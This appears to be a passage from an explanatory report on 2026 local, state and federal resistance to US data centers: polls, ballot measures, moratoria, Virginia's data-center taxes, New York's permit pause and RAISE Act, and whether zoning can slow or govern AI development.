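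The June spike therefore shows how quickly the wish to pause spread among local officials, but it is weak evidence of how much capacity was lost. Moratoria in places without a project could still matter later, because they leave developers fewer places to move.

### Polls, ballots and Reddit

National polls show that few Americans want a data center nearby. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which 11% would support building an AI data center in their community. In a June Heatmap poll reported by Rogelberg, seven in ten opposed data centers near their homes. Neither article gives the sample size or the exact question, and the other 89% in the Amherst poll may include people who were neutral or unsure.

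Questions about specific harms drew milder answers. The Pew Research Center found in 2026 that 39% of Americans thought data centers hurt the environment, while 4% thought they helped. The split was 38% to 6% on home energy costs and 30% to 6% on the quality of life of people nearby, so less than half gave the negative answer on each question. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) cites these results alongside a 2025 survey by Airedale by Modine, in which 45% expected a data center to benefit their community and 19% expected harm. Airedale sells cooling equipment to data centers, which is a reason for caution, but the wording of the question probably matters too.

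A national sample can represent adults in general, but it includes very few people who live beside a proposed site, who are the ones that fill county hearings.

NBC's November 2026 exit poll surveyed only people who had just voted. Whalen reports that 56% called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, and the responses don't show which side voters took on either.

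The local ballot results are stronger evidence because they were real decisions, although some measures were only advisory. By late on election night, 33 measures to restrict data centers had passed or were leading. Supporters of data centers had won only one contest, in North Dakota, and about a dozen places had not reported. The measures included outright bans, limits on energy use and requirements for voter approval.

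Measures usually reach the ballot where people have already organized, so these places were not a random sample. In Ohio, 21 municipalities held votes, many on measures that a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped draft. The campaign had failed to get a statewide ban on data centers above 25 megawatts onto the ballot, according to Kuo (2026), in *Data Centers Are Becoming A Big Problem For Big Tech—And Trump*.

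Koyama and colleagues looked at why people object. They collected 798 Reddit posts and 102,328 comments, running to January 2026, and had an AI model label each post's position. It labeled 31% as against data centers, 12% as in favor and 57% as taking no position. Posts against data centers drew 8.5 times as many comments as posts in favor. The researchers then sorted the opposing posts by argument:

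- 43% were about the use of scarce resources, mainly water and electricity;
- 34% were about secrecy and disputed approvals;
- 13% were political calls for a halt, many of them about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a national pause;
- 8% asked who profits and who pays.

The labeling rules affected these results because the model had to count as opposition any post expressing concern about water or electricity, as well as news reports of a rejected project. Someone who worried about water but would accept a well-designed building therefore counted as an opponent. The count of favorable posts is even less reliable, since the researchers kept only 12 of the 96 for analysis and set the rest aside as mislabeled or without a clear theme.

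The study can't estimate how many people oppose data centers, because Reddit users are not a cross-section of the public and some of the posts were about Canada. Its list of arguments is more useful, especially the large share about secrecy and approvals. Tax payments and cooling systems would not resolve those complaints. The lawsuits in Prince William and Botetourt were about similar complaints.

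### How much developers are building

In October 2026 the United States had 181 data centers under construction and 539 planned, according to the map in Davis and Olson's article. They also report SemiAnalysis's estimate that the industry may add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Construction on nearly half of that capacity was already well advanced, and developers had signed $1 trillion in leases.

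Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a much gloomier forecast in February from the data firm Sightline Climate, which said up to half of the world's projects due that year could be delayed. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that Sightline mostly tracks large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. Sightline counted about 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States for 2026, while SemiAnalysis, partly using satellite images, found more than that at the two largest cloud companies alone. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centers that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that developers build to rent out.

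SemiAnalysis is defending a product against its competitors, and a forecast can be stable without being accurate. But satellite images of construction are better evidence than press releases. SemiAnalysis also acknowledges delays, including at Project Jupiter, where it now expects the first power in 2029 instead of 2027 because the site lacks a gas pipeline.

Construction data from other firms is mixed. In February, Innis (2026) reported in *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies* that construction in major North American markets had fallen for the first time since 2020 because of project delays. By the fall, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described growth nationwide. Both reports can be true if construction is spreading beyond the established markets.

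The resistance of 2026 could still have a large effect, but it would come later. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so most buildings due in 2027 must have had their land and permits before the June wave of moratoria. The campuses that opponents stopped in 2026 were mostly early proposals, which SemiAnalysis places in 2028 or later. It counts Compass's withdrawn project in Prince William among these proposals, which it says "existed only on paper".

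The canceled proposals were large as announced. The $16 billion Saline Township campus has a planned demand of about 1.4 gigawatts, and a $9.7 billion proposal in Troup County, Georgia, would have needed nearly 0.6, which works out to roughly $12 billion to $16 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, Heatmap's $260 billion would equal 16 to 22 gigawatts, or about a third to nearly half of the 2027 estimate. The capacity would be lower if many of the announced values included the chips, which cost more than the buildings. Many of these projects would have failed anyway for lack of customers or power.

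### The Digital Gateway as a share of the total

Opponents put the Digital Gateway's demand at 3 to 6 gigawatts. That estimate is plausible for the project's size, though opponents had a reason to choose a high number. Bommarito gives 200 to 400 watts per square foot as typical of the largest data centers, and the project's 22 million square feet would need 4.4 to 8.8 gigawatts at that density.

The campus's 3 to 6 gigawatts would equal 6% to 12% of the 50 gigawatts the country may add in 2027, but no developer could have opened its 37 buildings in one year. If construction had taken ten years, which is an assumption and not a published schedule, the campus would have added 0.3 to 0.6 gigawatts a year, or about 1% of the 2027 rate.

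The loss of Digital Gateway, one of the largest campuses ever proposed, makes little difference to the national pace of construction, though many such losses would add up. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* estimates that 25 cancellations in 2025 eliminated at least 4.7 gigawatts of planned capacity, about the size of Digital Gateway alone.

### Which projects can move

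Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that an experienced developer who meets resistance rarely gives up the project. The developer withdraws before a formal vote, so opponents elsewhere can't cite a public rejection, and then tries a friendlier county or land that needs fewer approvals. Large companies hold several sites at once for this reason. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives the example of a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. Neither source gives a figure for how often this happens.

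Moving a project usually delays it as well. Grid connections take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to SemiAnalysis. Opposition can also spread to nearby towns. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a moratorium after Google proposed a campus in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota.

How far a project can move depends on what its computers will do. In *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, Ma (2026) reviews research on how companies choose sites and finds that electric power matters most. Fiber connections and proximity to internet exchanges rank nearly as high, especially for work that is sensitive to delay.

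Training a large AI model requires very fast links between the chips inside a campus, but not a fast connection to users. When training is finished, the company can copy the model to data centers anywhere. Developers can therefore build a training campus wherever they can get enough land and electricity.

Online services are more limited in where they can run. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip between Northern Virginia and Texas, roughly 2,000 kilometers apart, takes at least 20 milliseconds. That is too slow for some financial systems and for databases that must keep copies in several buildings exactly synchronized. Cloud companies put such buildings close together, which is one reason Northern Virginia's cluster keeps growing. An extra 20 milliseconds matters little for a chatbot that takes seconds to write an answer, so much of the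 computing used to run AI models could also move elsewhere.

Several of the best-known AI campuses have met resistance, with different results. Construction went ahead in Saline Township, Project Jupiter is running late, and the Memphis project moved. In rural Ohio, OpenAI took a 20-year lease on a campus with 9.2 gigawatts of planned gas power, two months after the statewide petition against large data centers failed. These well-known cases can't show what share of the largest AI sites faces opposition.

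The map still shows planned and active construction clustered most densely in Northern Virginia, Texas and Georgia. Georgia also had the third-highest number of moratoria in Bommarito's April survey, after Ohio and Michigan. He traces the concentrations of moratoria to specific large proposals, so states with many moratoria are often states where developers want to build. A simple comparison of states therefore can't show whether moratoria drive projects away.

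Where the Digital Gateway's computing would have gone instead depends on who its tenants were, and their names do not appear in the court record. Companies that wanted to be near Ashburn's fiber and existing cloud services would have looked for other land in Virginia or Maryland, where they would have met many of the same objections. Companies that wanted the space for AI training could have gone to any state with enough power.

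## What local, state and federal rules can govern

Zoning governs what is built on a piece of land and how it affects the neighbors, so Prince William County could vote on 37 data centers without knowing who would use them. The Digital Gateway rezonings capped building heights at 60 feet on the southern tract, 83 on the northern one and 85 on most of the middle one, according to Raphael. A county can also require setbacks (minimum distances from a property line) and road improvements. It can set terms for backup generators, although the state issues the permits for their exhaust.

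The project's noise limits, 60 decibels by day and 55 by night, exempted construction and emergency generators. Building 37 data centers could have taken many years, so the construction exemption mattered a great deal to the neighbors. The developers had offered these terms, and the county board had the power to reject the rezonings until it got better ones.

Virginia's land-use law gives a county no say over which models a company trains, how it tests them or who may use them. Inspectors at the property line could not tell a building that trains a frontier model from one that renders films, and a tenant can switch between these uses without asking the county board.

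Counties can demand information before they approve a project, but they often get only an estimate. In *Beyond PUE*, Sultana and Ahmed (2026) examined public records for three data centers in Illinois. For a 14-building campus in Yorkville, the projected water use went from 500,000 gallons a day to 310,000, then 350,000, then 42,500. The city will fine the operator if the campus uses more than 71,400 gallons in a day. In DeKalb, the city reads Meta's water meter, but outsiders can't get the readings. The third project, in Sangamon County, had no public water limit when the county board approved it 17-10. Sultana and Ahmed want permits to require regular audits, with direct access to the meters. These audits would cover only resource use, emissions, compliance and local disclosure, not AI models.

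### Taxes, permits and grid connections in the states

States have more tools than counties. They can tax data centers, withhold environmental permits and control access to the grid.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Virginia: early end to the sales-tax exemption | Blocked in budget talks |
| Virginia: tax on data centers' electricity | In force until June 30, 2028 |
| New York: pause on state permits for large sites | In force |
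| New York: Responsible Data Center Development Act | Through the legislature, not yet signed |
| Maine: 18-month statewide pause | Blocked by veto |
| Texas: grid-connection pause and audit | Ordered in August 2026 |

Virginia exempts large data centers from sales tax on computers, software, chillers and generators. An operator generally qualifies by investing $150 million and creating 50 well-paid jobs (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). The legislature's audit commission put the cost at $928.6 million in fiscal 2023. Dogwood's *Billion-dollar data center tax break preserved in budget deal* (2026) gives $1.6 billion for 2025, and Potomac Local News gives nearly $2 billion a year. The highest figure is plausible because operators reported $33.2 billion in exempt purchases in fiscal 2025, and Northern Virginia's 6% sales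 tax on that amount would have been $1.99 billion. The auditors also estimated that each dollar of lost tax generated about 48 cents in other state revenue, so the net cost is closer to half the total.

In February 2026, Senate Democrats led by Louise Lucas proposed ending the exemption in 2027, eight years early. Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats replied that this would break a contract and could hurt the state's business climate, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. The dispute delayed the state budget until June, when legislators kept the exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centers use. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) notes that the tax also applies to power that data centers generate themselves.

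A campus drawing a steady gigawatt would owe about $96 million a year in tax. But the state refunds whatever it collects above $600 million, which it would reach once its data centers averaged about 6.2 gigawatts in total. Beyond that point, a new campus would add no revenue from the tax and would lower the effective rate for the others. The tax therefore raises revenue but does little to discourage building.

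Cardinal News' *General Assembly passes a budget consumption tax for data centers included* (2026) describes the other parts of the deal. State agencies must write noise standards for data centers, identify areas where cooling water is scarce, and collect data on energy, water and generator use. A legislative panel is due to make recommendations on the exemption by December 15. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, said Virginia was "no longer a reliable partner". Brennan Gilmore of Clean Virginia, a renewable-energy group, thought the deal favored the industry. Nothing in the deal concerned AI models, and neither Levi nor Gilmore was arguing about them.

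New York went further and imposed the first statewide moratorium. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental department to stop processing many permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more until another agency finishes studying their effects. Applications the department had already declared complete can go ahead. So can projects that need only local approvals, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) pointed out that the order has no deadline, although the governor's press release described a pause of up to a year.

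It is unclear how much capacity the order delayed. The order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data-center requests awaiting a grid connection in May, but that whole queue probably includes projects that the order doesn't affect or that nobody will build. The $10 billion in the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) would buy only 0.6 to 0.8 gigawatts, at $12 billion to $16 billion per gigawatt. Yet one proposal in Genesee County alone has an announced cost of $19.4 billion. Hochul's staff would say only that they expected the order to affect projects still needing discretionary state permits, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

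The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including those of Empire AI, the state's academic AI consortium. A state can evidently sort data centers by purpose, but these exemptions don't depend on how dangerous the work is. A university could train a risky model in an exempt data center, while a new 60-megawatt data center for payroll records would have to wait.

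New York's legislature had passed a broader bill on June 4. It would apply to data centers as small as 1 megawatt and require developers to tell residents before a hearing about a project's expected energy and water use and its public subsidies, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). On December 2, supporters were still pressing Hochul to sign it, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

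Maine almost acted first. According to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, its legislators approved an 18-month pause on large new facilities, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Mills had wanted an exemption for a project at a former paper mill in Jay.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on grid connections and an audit, Data Center Watch reported. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* dates the pause to August 3. Texas counties have very little zoning power, but the state can restrict data centers by controlling access to the grid. As around Dublin, developers that can generate their own electricity may be able to avoid this restriction.

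### State laws on the models themselves

New York also has a law that governs AI developers directly. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Like a California law already in force, it requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains. Developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties apply to the company, so it can't avoid them by training a model in Virginia if it offers that model in New York.

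Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip's speed and power use make it possible to compare that threshold with the 50-megawatt limit in Hochul's building order. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, and performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. A 50-megawatt site could run about 36,000 of them and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 weeks, or sooner with newer chips. A site just under the limit could therefore train a model that the RAISE Act covers, while the building order would delay a much larger site that only streamed video.

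### Federal permits, land and preemption

Federal policy has mostly favored construction. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, still in force, that directs agencies to speed up environmental reviews for AI data centers needing more than 100 megawatts and to make federal land available. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites that month, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. Local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land, so these sites could let developers avoid county boards. Projects there would still need electricity and, in most cases, state environmental permits. These policies would not have saved the Digital Gateway, which was on private land.

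A second order, from December 2025, aims to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order is in force but can't preempt any state law without further agency action or a court case. The order also calls for a proposed national law that would replace many state AI rules but leave those on data-center infrastructure in place, apart from general permitting reforms. It therefore mainly targets laws like the RAISE Act rather than the zoning powers that can stop a data-center campus.

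In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to impose a national moratorium on building AI data centers until Congress adopts safeguards, including government review of AI products before release. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar rules. Congress has not passed it. More than 230 environmental groups have also called for a pause, according to TechCrunch's *New York lawmakers propose a three-year pause on new data centers*.

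### Local resistance as a way to slow AI

Local opposition to data centers might help govern the AI models inside them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because governments can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it. A county board controls one of the approvals a developer may need before adding computing power. Refusing or delaying approval could give legislators and safety researchers more time, and public hearings could force companies to disclose their plans. In December 2025, Sanders said a national moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

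One objection is that developers will build somewhere else, as some already have. A move from Virginia to Texas would do little to weaken oversight of AI models, since counties in neither state regulate them, but a move abroad might. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI, argues that democracies need to stay ahead in developing it. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) asked for faster permits and the use of federal land. The company has a stake in these policies because it needs data-center capacity.

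Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone if development continues, has no such interest. In a 2023 essay in Time, he called for a worldwide shutdown of large computing clusters. He and Amodei disagree about whether to build, but both positions imply that local refusals alone are not enough.

Supporters of a pause can reply that moving takes time and that every refusal leaves fewer sites. The federal government can also withhold export licenses for the chips a foreign campus would need, and the Sanders bill would go further. This reply is a good defense of a national moratorium but a much weaker defense of a county's pause, because a county has no control over chip exports.

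Zoning also can't separate dangerous computing from harmless computing. If capacity runs short, the AI company decides what to cut, and it might keep its largest training run while rationing customers or safety experiments. Algorithms would keep improving while buildings were delayed, so progress could jump when they opened. A supporter of zoning limits could answer that gigawatt campuses are mostly for AI, which makes size a crude but usable filter. Size works better as a filter for a campus with a known AI tenant than for one like the Digital Gateway, whose tenants were never named.

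Most local opponents also want something other than changes to the AI itself. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who backs New York's broader bill, described a pause as time to "have a plan", according to WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). None of the four main groups of objections in the Reddit study by Koyama and colleagues was about dangerous models. A developer that supplies its own power, quiets its fans and pays for a sports facility may satisfy a town without changing the AI.

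Disclosure looks more promising than delay, because a county can ask for it without stopping the project. According to Data Center Watch, some states have begun to restrict the nondisclosure agreements that developers ask local officials to sign. A permit could require the tenant's name and regular meter readings. Outsiders could use the readings to estimate how much training the site was capable of, but not what the resulting model could do.

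In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported. Such a rule would apply wherever a company trained its model, and would not affect servers used for other work, such as payroll.
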